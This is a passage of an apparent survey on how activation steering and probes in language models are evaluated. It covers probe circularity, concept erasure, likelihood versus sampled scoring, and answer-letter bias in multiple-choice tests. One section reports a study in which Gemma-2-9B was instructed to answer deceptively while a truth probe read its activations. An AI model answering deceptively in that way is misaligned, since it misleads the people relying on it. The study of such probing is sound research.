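This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features by AUROC gave no improvement. But Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches. A very good match may be a feature that represents the concept, in which case its decoder direction should also steer. The best available match for an arbitrary concept may be a feature that just happens to be active on similar texts.

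### Information that is readable but no longer used

Where the information is stored matters as well as its direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show this in a small vision transformer they trained to count black shapes in an image. The model computes a token for each image patch and an extra token, CLS, that gathers information for the final answer. They trained probes to read the count from these tokens. They also copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed accordingly.

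In the final layers, probes read the count from the tokens on the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens didn't change the answer because the model had already moved the information it used into the CLS token. In the middle layers, probes did badly on the shape tokens, yet swapping a single one between an image with one shape and an image with two could flip the answer. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy from the middle layers on, but swapping that token changed the answer only near the end, probably because later layers were still writing to it.

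This is one 12-layer model on artificial images, with 20 pairs of images for the swaps, and swapping a whole activation isn't the same as adding a vector. But Sadeghi and Becker's measurements across layers show something similar for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layer | Best probe's AUROC | Effect of mean difference on truthfulness margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 |
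| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 |

A probe detected truthfulness almost as well at layer 28 as at layer 14, but steering at layer 28 had almost no effect, even though the off-target KL was nearly five times as high. Sentiment steering showed no such decline in Llama, possibly because the sentiment score depended only on the next word, which late layers influence directly. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how late in the network steering still works.

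### Probe directions that did steer free text

Martorell and Bianchi (2026) provide the most favourable evidence for probe directions in *Don't Ask*, a study of whether models' numeric ratings of their own states match their activations. They built directions for four contrasts (sad or happy, bored or interested, distracted or focused, impulsive or planning) in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each direction is the difference between the two group means, with every coordinate divided by its within-group variance. This gives (2, 20) in the two-coordinate example, so these directions have the kind of noise correction that weakened steering in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

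To check the directions, Martorell and Bianchi steered each model both ways along them on 20 user messages at three strengths. A judge model saw the two replies in random order and chose the one that better expressed the concept, such as happiness. Its choice matched the intended direction above chance for all 32 combinations of model and concept, with rates from 63% to 97% and a median of 82%. Because both replies came from a steered model, general damage to the text can't easily explain the result.

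The same directions also worked as detectors. Martorell and Bianchi told a model to answer in a happy or a sad way, then removed the instruction before reading the activations. The happy reply scored higher than the sad one. Scores were in the expected order for all 32 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. They had chosen the layers by how well the directions separated held-out texts, so in this case selecting for detection led to directions that steered.

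Having a judge compare text steered towards happiness with text steered towards sadness can show that the direction affects the text, but not that it is the best direction. The mean difference might have steered better at the same off-target KL, or reached the same accuracy at a lower off-target KL.

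## Probe readings taken after the intervention

Researchers also use probes to check whether steering worked. They run the probe on the steered activations and take a higher score as a sign that the model now represents the concept more strongly. This check is circular at the layer where they added the vector, because the activations being scored include that vector.

### Why the score has to rise

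For a linear probe with weights w, steering changes the score of an activation h from w·h to

w·(h + cv) = w·h + c(w·v)

Steering adds the same amount, c(w·v), to the probe's score for every input, where w is the probe's weight vector, v is the steering vector and c is the steering coefficient. If w·v is positive, a large enough c puts every input on the positive side of the probe, whatever the later layers do.

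Adding a steering vector can raise a linear probe's score even if the model ignores the vector, and training a second probe on different examples doesn't solve this. Suppose the steering vector v is the mean difference, μ⁺ − μ⁻, and w is the probe's weight vector. Then w·v is the probe's average score on positive examples minus its average score on negative ones. This is positive for any useful probe, so adding v must raise the score. A random vector is also a poor control. It is nearly perpendicular to w and hardly changes the score, so the steering vector would seem to have a specific effect even if the model ignored both vectors.

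*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) describes a case in which a model produced similar text with and without steering, and mentioned "service" in both. Steering raised the share of SAE features related to service from 4.41% to 15.91%, which the paper counts as successful extraction of the concept. But like a linear probe, an SAE encoder computes dot products with the activation, so a steering vector aligned with the encoder's weights for those features raises them directly.

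Reading the probe at a later layer is less circular, because the layers in between can weaken or undo the change. The reading still isn't fully independent, since the residual stream carries the vector forward. Subtracting cv before the reading would leave only what the model computed in response. A stricter check is to run the finished text through the unsteered model. When Hundia and colleagues did this with free text, their projections were mostly near chance at identifying successful replies.

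Separately trained probes are more useful when they also test for side effects. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited activations in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, to change whether it treated a subject as singular or plural. They trained validation probes on separate data to measure whether the edit produced the intended reading (completeness) and whether it left the reading for another noun in the sentence unchanged (selectivity). Edits that scored well on both had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb form. This supports the use of probe checks, though the evidence comes from one model and one grammatical task.

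### Speech models whose probes moved more than their transcripts

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied three speech recognisers, Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large, which make more transcription errors for some groups of speakers than for others. HuBERT's word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words divided by words spoken) was 12.0% for native Spanish speakers reading an English passage and 3.3% for native English speakers. The researchers tested whether moving the activations for one group's speech towards those for the other's would narrow such gaps, and compared probe readings with transcription errors.

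Linear probes were first trained at every layer on recordings from two collections. On the larger one, Common Voice, the best probes identified the speaker's sex with a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged across groups) of 0.92 to 0.94, where guessing gives 0.50. They scored 0.54 to 0.70 for accent and 0.35 to 0.40 for age, compared with about 0.2 for guessing.

They then steered the clips from the group with more errors, using either the mean difference or the probe's weights. After a broad search over layers and strengths, they reran 22 selected settings. In four of these, they compared the change in errors with the target rate, the share of steered clips that a probe assigned to the other group:

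| Model and direction | Target rate just after steering | Word error rate before | Change in points | Initial gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, male to female | 5.5% → 99.9% | 12.8% | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | 27.6% | −0.44 | 9.87 |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English | 2.8% → 47.2% | 12.0% | −0.68 | 8.66 |
| Wav2Vec2, male to female | 8.1% → 99.9% | 36.8% | +0.12 | 3.55 |

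The smallest probe shift came with the largest improvement. One of the near-total shifts, in Wav2Vec2, came with slightly more errors, but the increase is within the noise, so the result shows no benefit but doesn't establish harm.

Errors clearly fell in nine of the 22 reruns, each time by less than 0.7 percentage points. Nine more had uncertain reductions and four had none. The best result, from only 36 clips, closed about 8% of the gap between Spanish and English speakers. In Whisper, the reduction was nearly a third of the gap between men and women, but that gap was small. These gains are probably overstated, because Bourrel and colleagues chose most of the settings because they had looked promising in the earlier search. They also didn't test random vectors, which might have produced some of the same gains.

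A probe shift that fades by the last layer is a warning sign. Reading the probe at a later layer would have revealed the Wav2Vec2 failure, since the target rate at the last layer was 40.6% with steering and 39.7% without. But a shift that lasts doesn't guarantee much benefit. In Whisper, steering still raised the target rate from 5.1% to 96.5% at the last layer, yet errors fell by only 0.24 points.

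Probe accuracy also did not consistently predict which layers were best to steer. For the speaker's sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit across layers was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. The benefits in Whisper were so small that noise could have hidden a real relationship.

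A transcript doesn't normally reveal the speaker's sex or age, so the model's representation of the speaker might not have been causing the errors. Steering could then have changed that representation without reducing them. The study is good evidence against treating a probe shift as a fairness improvement, but weaker evidence that the probes misread the model's representation of the speaker.

### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

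In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured a probe's score and the model's answer under the same interventions. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. At layer 20, their truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

Researchers ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features first by the alignment between each feature's decoder direction and the probe's weights, then by the gradient of the model's margin between "True" and "False" with respect to the feature's activity. Only about 12% of the top features in one ranking were also at the top of the other.

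Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted the contributions of selected features from the residual stream. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score more than removing the shared ones, with relative shifts of 0.24 and 0.05. The model always answered "True" or "False", so garbled text can't explain the flips.

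Part of the shared features' advantage comes from the gradient ranking, which already selects features for their influence on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller (12% against 8.5%).

A comparison of different sets of 16 features also complicates the contrast between probe and behaviour:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in probe score |
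|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to probe score, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with probe weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The set of features that changed the probe's score most also flipped the most answers. Tiwari and colleagues chose these features by how much each contributed to the probe's score on real inputs, so rarely active features ranked low. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The probe was therefore a useful guide to the model's answers, although a feature's alignment with the probe's weights was not.

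Of the 90 answers that changed in a sample of 800, 86 went from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes didn't make the model more honest.

### What it means when a probe falls to chance

Studies that remove a concept often cite a drop in probe accuracy to chance as evidence that the removal worked. If they delete the original probe's direction and then reuse that probe, the drop is guaranteed. They need to train a new probe on the edited activations to test whether the concept can still be decoded.

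*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example of how information can remain after a probe stops detecting it. Suppose an activation contains the same value twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. Shrinking a direction instead of deleting it removes even less. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), new probes had an average accuracy of 0.893 both before and after such an edit.

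Iterative nullspace projection repeats the deletion. It trains a probe, removes its directions, and continues until no new linear probe does better than guessing the most common class. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict words, which it did with about 94% accuracy before the edit:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word accuracy after | After removing as many random directions |
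|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could detect where phrases began from BERT's representations, but removing that information didn't hurt the model's word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted almost all of BERT's 768 dimensions.

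*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs far fewer deletions. It rests on a theorem: linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by standard training losses, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. For two groups, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − Δμ · [w·(h − μ)] / (w·Δμ)

where μ is the overall mean and w is the noise-corrected probe Σ⁻¹Δμ. The edit measures the concept along the probe direction but subtracts it along the mean difference. With groups of equal size, the positive mean lies at μ + ½Δμ, so the fraction is ½ and the edit moves it to μ. The negative mean moves there too.

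To remove part of speech from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, and 20 rounds of iterative projection deleted 360. With LEACE, the layer where removal did the most damage changed from 6 to 11, so the earlier method had probably damaged other information. In LLaMA 7B, using LEACE at every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, and removing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method with the same linear guarantee raised the loss to 3.24. Linear probes would be at chance after either method, so they can't show how much of the damage comes from losing the concept.

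Information can also remain when a probe's accuracy falls to chance. If one group's values are half −1 and half +1 and the other group's are all 0, the means are equal, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests its edits with several kinds of nonlinear classifier, since one kind can miss what another detects. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can rank groups above chance after an edit makes their means equal. Suppose nine tenths of one group score 1 and the rest −9, while everyone in the other group scores 0. Both means are 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

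A concept erased at one layer can become readable again later in the network. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports using LEACE to erase a measure of galaxies' spatial extent after an early block. One attention step later, linear probes could read the measure almost as well as without the edit. Probing later in the network can therefore reveal a failed removal that probing only the edited layer would miss.

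### Behaviour after removal

Jiang retrained probes and measured task accuracy after the same deletions, using small models trained on tasks such as parity, which means tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. On parity and a task about permutations, deleting a single probe direction left the information readable and removed at most 5% of the models' accuracy. Deleting directions repeatedly removed 78–98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task, compared with at most 4% for random directions. The small loss after a single deletion therefore didn't show that the models weren't using the information.

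In one run, however, the new probe's accuracy on parity fell to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the model still solved the task as well as before. The model may have used a nonlinear form of the information that the probe couldn't detect. In two larger pretrained models, probes usually stayed above chance after 256 deletions, though the deletions reduced above-chance accuracy on parity by 71% and 89%.

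*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) measured generated text after removing a direction that separates Chinese from English. Given Chinese prompts, Qwen 3.5-2B normally wrote 89% of its characters in Chinese. Removing the direction at early or middle layers didn't change that share, but removing it at the last layer reduced it to 18%. The lack of effect at earlier layers is ambiguous for the reason Jiang gives, since removing one direction may have left the language readable from other directions.

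Removing a direction can also affect one ability and spare another. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deleted the direction between text and image representations in Chameleon-7B. The model's accuracy fell by 27.6 points on written navigation problems but rose by 5.6 points on logical expressions. None of 101 random directions produced a comparable contrast. In two other models, probes could read spatial information from the pathway for understanding images, but removing directions there didn't selectively harm spatial reasoning.

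### Steering vectors without the matching feature

Conversely, steering can change behaviour without producing the expected internal sign. In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. Shukla reasons that if a steering vector encodes its concept, breaking the vector down into SAE features should recover the matching feature more often than chance.

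The matching SAE feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four out of 950, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Some vectors aligned with SAE features, but mostly with ones for formatting and syntax. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour, which Shukla trained by gradient descent, were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts.

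This is good evidence that looking for a steering vector's named feature can't confirm the vector, since that test would reject the most effective vectors. It is much weaker evidence that the vectors don't encode their concepts, partly because SAEs can decompose steering vectors misleadingly. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, ran a CAA vector for corrigibility through an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Four of its five most active features were also among the top five for a vector of zeros.

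The SAE's encoder adds a fixed bias before deciding which features are active, and a steering vector is so much shorter than a normal activation that this bias dominates the result. Lengthening the vector doesn't fix the problem, because the vector is a difference between activations and so lacks components that all normal activations share. SAEs also can't give a feature negative activity, but 51.2% of the features active on Mayne and colleagues' training prompts were more active on the negative prompts. If a vector works by suppressing a feature, that feature would therefore seem not to be involved.

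Comparing a steering vector directly with the features' decoder directions avoids the bias problem, so Shukla's finding of near-orthogonality may be more reliable than the recovery rate. But the comparison still depends on having the right feature for each concept. In Wu and colleagues' AxBench, the source of many of Shukla's concepts, SAE features chosen by their labels were poor detectors of those concepts. Arad and colleagues also found that a feature that responds to a concept often doesn't produce it. A concept may also be shared among several features, in which case none of them has to match the vector closely.

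Even with perfect labels, an effective vector could be orthogonal to the feature, because many directions can have similar effects on the output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes a related case with function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translating a word. Some of these vectors steered the model with over 90% accuracy, although passing them through the unembedding matrix gave incoherent lists of tokens. Nonlinear probes could read the missing information in five of the ten cases tested, but no decoder could in the other five.

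A steering vector can also work for a different reason than its name suggests. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports a set of directions that could turn language models' wrong judgements about arithmetic into correct ones, so the directions appeared to represent truth. On new examples, a probe trained on those directions to predict the correct answer did no better than chance, while one trained to predict the model's own answer always predicted it correctly.

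## What likelihood shifts and multiple-choice scores measure

Likelihood measurements are closer to behaviour than probe readings are, because they use the probabilities from which the model samples its words. But the experimenter chooses which words to score, and steering can change their probabilities for reasons unrelated to the intended behaviour.

### Three ways to score an answer

Suppose a question has a target answer and an alternative, labelled A and B, and the model's logits for the two letters are z⁺ and z⁻. The answer probability, which Panickssery and colleagues use, is the target letter's share of the probability that the two letters have between them:

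P = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

The logit difference leaves out the softmax:

m = z⁺ − z⁻

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, prefer the logit difference because it probably responds more linearly to changes in activations. For a single question, the logit difference m and the probability P carry the same information, since P = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), but their averages over several questions can rank steering vectors differently. Suppose two questions have logit differences of 4 and −0.5. One vector raises only the first, to 8, and another raises only the second, to 0.5. The first vector raises the average logit difference more (by 2, against 0.5), but the second raises the average probability more (by 12 percentage points, against 1) and is the only one that changes an answer.

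Both scores leave out all tokens except the answer letters. If "A" has a probability of 0.02, "B" has 0.01 and "I" has most of the rest, P is 0.67, although the model will almost certainly start its reply with "I".

When the answers are phrases or sentences, researchers score them token by token. For an answer y with K tokens, t₁ to t_K, after a prompt x, the mean log-likelihood is

s(y) = (1/K) Σ log P(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

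and the likelihood margin is s(y⁺) − s(y⁻). For single-token answers, this equals the logit difference.

Dividing by K keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they are long, but it can change which answer scores highest. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.4 per token is about twice as likely as a five-token answer with 0.6 per token, yet its mean log-likelihood is lower (−0.92 against −0.51). The mean can also obscure a decisive change in one token. If steering makes the key word in a 20-token answer seven times as likely and doesn't affect the other 19 tokens, the mean rises by only about 0.1. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* uses the summed log-likelihood instead, including the token that ends the answer.

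Neither version gives the probability that the model will express the answer, because most answers can be worded in many ways. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer's probability as the total probability of all the continuations that give it. Suppose a model agrees to a request with the exact words "Yes, I agree" 10% of the time and in other words 40% of the time. If steering changes these figures to 20% and 10%, the scored wording becomes twice as likely while agreement falls from 50% to 30%. Having the model reply with a letter avoids this problem because there is only one way to give each answer, but the result may then depend on the letters.

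### How far a margin has to move

The same shift in logit difference can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where it starts:

| Logit difference | Shift | Target's probability | Does the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 → −1 | 3 | 0.02 → 0.27 | No |
| 2 → 5 | 3 | 0.88 → 0.99 | No |
| −0.1 → 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.48 → 0.52 | Yes |

Only the smallest of these shifts changes the model's choice under greedy decoding. Under ordinary sampling, the shift from −4 to −1 has the largest effect, because the model goes from choosing the target about once in 56 attempts to more than once in four.

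Therefore, no single threshold can mark the point where behaviour changes. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts steering as effective on a prompt if the logit difference moves at least 0.2 in the intended direction, but acknowledges that nobody has established how large a shift must be to change behaviour meaningfully. A shift of exactly 0.2 changes the answer probability by at most 5 percentage points, so a vector could pass this test on every prompt and barely affect the model's choices.

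A large average shift can also come from strengthening choices that the model would have made anyway. Yu and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B with the mean difference between its activations on correct and wrong answers, and tested it on questions about social bias and safety. The answer that was more probable before steering, whether correct or wrong, gained more log-likelihood than the other.

Suppose such a vector adds 1 to the lead of whichever answer is ahead, and the model is right on 70% of questions. The average logit difference rises by 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3), but no answer changes. Yu and colleagues' steering result comes from one small model, but other researchers can easily check for the same pattern by reporting the shift separately for questions the unsteered model gets right and those it gets wrong.

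### Likelihoods of written continuations

Pres and colleagues gave an early critique of how researchers measured steering. They argued that an evaluation should meet four requirements:

1. It uses open-ended prompts that resemble the intended use.
2. It takes account of the model's confidence in the tokens it produces.
3. It allows comparisons between different behaviours.
4. It includes an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

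Multiple-choice tests fail the first requirement, and a corrigibility vector that worked with lettered options but not without them persuaded Pres and colleagues that this matters. Ratings of generated text fail the second. They designed a procedure to meet all four:

1. Take 50 open-ended prompts and have GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one that shows the target behaviour and one that opposes it.
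2. Compute the log-likelihood of each continuation under Llama 2 7B Chat, with and without steering.
3. Rescale the steered and unsteered likelihoods separately, each by the average of its most likely opposing continuation and its least likely target continuation.
4. Select the cases where the unsteered model showed the least preference for the behaviour, meaning the least likely target continuations and the most likely opposing ones.
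5. Report the average rise for the target continuations and the average fall for the opposing ones.

For the half of the continuations with the weakest initial preference, they found:

| Method and behaviour | Rise in target continuations | Fall in opposing continuations |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| CAA, less hallucination | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| CAA, more hallucination | 0.03 | 0.02 |
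| CAA, corrigibility | −0.001 | 0.04 |
| CAA, short-term rewards | −0.03 | 0.05 |

ITI worked in both directions. CAA for short-term rewards made both kinds of continuation less likely, but the margin between them would have shown only a gain of 0.02. Reporting the two changes separately is better because it reveals when both likelihoods fall, which could also happen if steering damages the model's text in general.

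Pres and colleagues conclude that CAA works less well than earlier reports suggested. Their likelihood results are fairly weak evidence for this, because the study used only 50 prompts, gave no confidence intervals, and scaled all the other continuations relative to the two most extreme ones.

The procedure also never uses text that the steered model writes. Llama might give all of GPT-4's continuations tiny probabilities, and steering could reorder them without changing any reply Llama would produce. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's text may be unusual for Llama, but they consider this less critical because they compare the same text before and after steering. The comparison removes any constant penalty for GPT-4's style, but it doesn't help if steering changes that penalty, for example by making Llama's own style more hesitant.

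Their best argument for looking at probabilities is the new car example. Llama, steered towards short-term rewards, still chose to wait, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" had another 0.16 between them. If "immediate", "shorter" and "short" all lead to answers that favour having the car now, more than half of all samples would have favoured it.

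This is a good reason not to judge a vector by one sample, but it isn't an argument against using generated text, because a dozen samples would almost certainly have included both answers. Pres and colleagues also concede that their metric can miss such cases, since it scores fixed continuations rather than all possible next tokens.

### Steering that works better for one letter

Tan and colleagues tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They applied each vector with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the average logit differences. They call the line's slope steerability. If the average logit difference rises steadily from −1 to 2 as the coefficient goes from −1 to 1, the steerability is 1.5.

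Randomising which letter stood for the target answer should have cancelled the contrast between "A" and "B" out of the vector. Yet in many datasets, steering was much stronger when the target had one particular letter. That letter was B in a dataset about corrigibility and A in one about a model's awareness of what it is. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering was usually stronger when the target was "Yes". In some datasets, letter and wording explained much of the variation in steering strength between questions, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

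Tan and colleagues found a bias towards one answer letter in the shift itself. A constant preference for a letter cancels when one subtracts the unsteered score from the steered one, but this bias remains. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference between the target answer and the alternative by 3 when the target is B and lowers it by 1 when the target is A. The average shift, 1, follows the meaning of the answer. The letter accounts for the other 2 logits, which are added when the target is B and subtracted when it is A. A test with equal numbers of A and B targets would show a modest gain, although the vector mainly pushes the model towards B.

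Steering also depended on the rest of the prompt. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the datasets that had been steerable before usually remained steerable, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But steering was weaker on average, and for several behaviours the vectors transferred badly. These tests kept the multiple-choice format, so they did not measure transfer to free text.

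### Relabelling the answers

Gao and colleagues separated meaning from letter by freezing a steering vector and changing only the labels on the answers:

1. They took scenarios from NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef.
2. They always listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and recorded activations just before the answer. The mean difference between, say, expected and taboo cases gave a CAA vector.
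3. They fixed the vector, layer and strength.
4. They assigned the three meanings to the letters in each of the five other possible ways. In each case they measured the shift in likelihood margin towards the original letters and the shift towards the intended meaning.
5. They subtracted the average effect of random vectors of the same length.

Gao and colleagues built a vector from taboo to expected with C as the target and A as the alternative. Suppose that A means "expected" in the test, B means "taboo" and C means "normal". If steering adds 3 to the log-probability of C, the shift is 3 towards the original letters and 0 towards the meaning. If it adds 3 to the log-probability of whichever letter means "expected", here A, the shift is 3 towards the meaning and −3 towards the original letters.

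They averaged the results over three such contrasts and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Meanings of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards original letters | Shift towards intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
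| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Under the original labels, steering multiplied the odds of the target by about 100, but this seems to overstate its control over the model's judgement. After relabelling, the shift towards the original letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

These numbers fit fairly well with a simple model in which steering has a letter effect and a meaning effect that add together, and each raises its target as much as it lowers the alternative. When a relabelling swaps only two letters, interference between the two effects cancels across the three contrasts. The three swaps in the table then give average effects of about 3.6 for letters and 0.9 for meaning, which add up to 4.5, close to the original 4.63. On this estimate, about four fifths of the apparent success came from the letters.

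Without steering, the models classified only 47–51% of cases correctly with the new labels, where guessing gives 33%. But the letter effect was still larger on the 309 pairs that models answered correctly under all six labellings, so difficulty with the new labels doesn't explain the result. Row position doesn't explain it either. When Gao and colleagues varied the order of the rows independently, the shift towards the original letter exceeded the shift towards the original row in every model. When they replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, the vectors pushed towards the corresponding label, such as Z or 3 instead of C, but more weakly.

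Most of the letter effect came from a small part of each vector. Gao and colleagues found the directions (4 to 16, depending on the model) along which activations most strongly affect the differences between the letters' logits. The component along these directions made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%. This partly follows from how the directions were chosen, since a component perpendicular to the letter gradients has no first-order effect on the letters. The remainder's effect on the meaning is more informative. It moved the probability margin towards the meaning by only 0.6 percentage points, against 1.8 for the whole vector, so removing the letter component didn't uncover a vector that controlled the judgement.

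### Where meaning won

The letter effect wasn't universal. In the NormBank test that also varied the labels and row order, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter:

| Model | Shift towards meaning | Towards original letter or its equivalent | Towards original row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
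| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the shift towards the meaning was larger in Qwen, while the shift towards the letters was larger in the other three models. On Social Chemistry 101, where the labels are bad, ok and good, the average shift towards the meaning was larger under all five relabellings.

The Social Chemistry result may be due more to the layer steered than to the dataset. Gao et al. steered about three quarters of the way through each network for NormBank and MNLI, but near the middle in three of the four models for Social Chemistry. When they steered halfway through on NormBank, meaning again had the larger effect, with a shift in probability margin of 0.126 against 0.065 for the letters. Panickssery et al. and Tan et al. steered Llama 2 7B at layer 13 of 32, so their vectors may depend less on letters than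 the main NormBank result suggests.

The letter effect also depends on how Gao and colleagues built the vectors. "Expected" was always labelled C, so the vectors could have encoded the letter as well as the meaning. When they instead averaged vectors from all six labellings, the letter effect weakened relative to the effect of meaning in every model, and only Mistral still followed the letters more than the meaning. The averaged vectors scored much lower under the original labels (1.26 against 4.62), but higher when the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" (3.91 against 2.85). A researcher who chose between the two sets by the original multiple-choice score would have rejected the vectors that follow meaning better.

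Some of the gain on label words may come from making a word more likely rather than from changing how the model judges the scenario. A control vector built from the label words alone, without any scenario, gained 2.62 on the same test.

A labelled test can also miss steering that works. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports a test of steering vectors for word tasks such as translation. The vectors were built from examples with unlabelled answers, but the test prompts assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on 70%. The vectors moved the margin between the labels away from the correct one, by 0.32 in Qwen and 0.25 in Llama, although they had shifted the models towards the correct answers when the models could give them as words. This isn't very surprising,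 since a vector that makes a model produce Spanish words needn't help it choose a label.

### What likelihoods reveal that samples miss

Comparing likelihoods can reveal changes too small to see in a reasonable number of samples. If steering raises the probability of an answer from 0.50 to 0.52, one pass with the vector and one without are enough to measure the difference. Sampling would require about 5,000 answers with the vector and 5,000 without for the expected difference to equal two standard errors.

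Probabilities also give a more precise average score from the same set of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example where questions vary evenly in difficulty, from ones the model never gets right to ones it always does. Using the probability of the correct answer instead of one sampled answer per question reduces the variance of the average score by two thirds, so a third as many questions give the same precision. This only works when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the answer's probability depends on the reasoning, which varies from sample to sample.

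Likelihoods are also useful for outputs that are rare but important. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries, harmful replies appear only after 10,000 or more samples. Suppose steering reduces the rate of a harmful reply from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If a researcher samples 100 replies each from the steered and unsteered models, there is a 90% chance that neither set contains a harmful one. Over a million conversations, the expected number of harmful replies falls from 1,000 to 100. If the harmful output is a specific string, such as a command that deletes a file, the researcher can measure the change without sampling, as a drop of 2.3 in the string's log-probability.

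A harmful reply can usually be worded in many ways, so the likelihood of one example can fall while the total probability of harmful replies rises. Estimating that total requires generated text, but not necessarily millions of independent samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a model write partial replies and periodically moves more of the sampling budget to the ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. The method samples only from the model under study and needs no extra training, so it should also work on a steered model.

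## Whether multiple-choice results carry over to free text

Studies that scored steering in both formats show that a vector's effect on multiple-choice answers often doesn't carry over to free text, although researchers assume it does when they choose a vector by its multiple-choice score. A vector can also score poorly on multiple choice and still change what the model writes.

### One request in two formats

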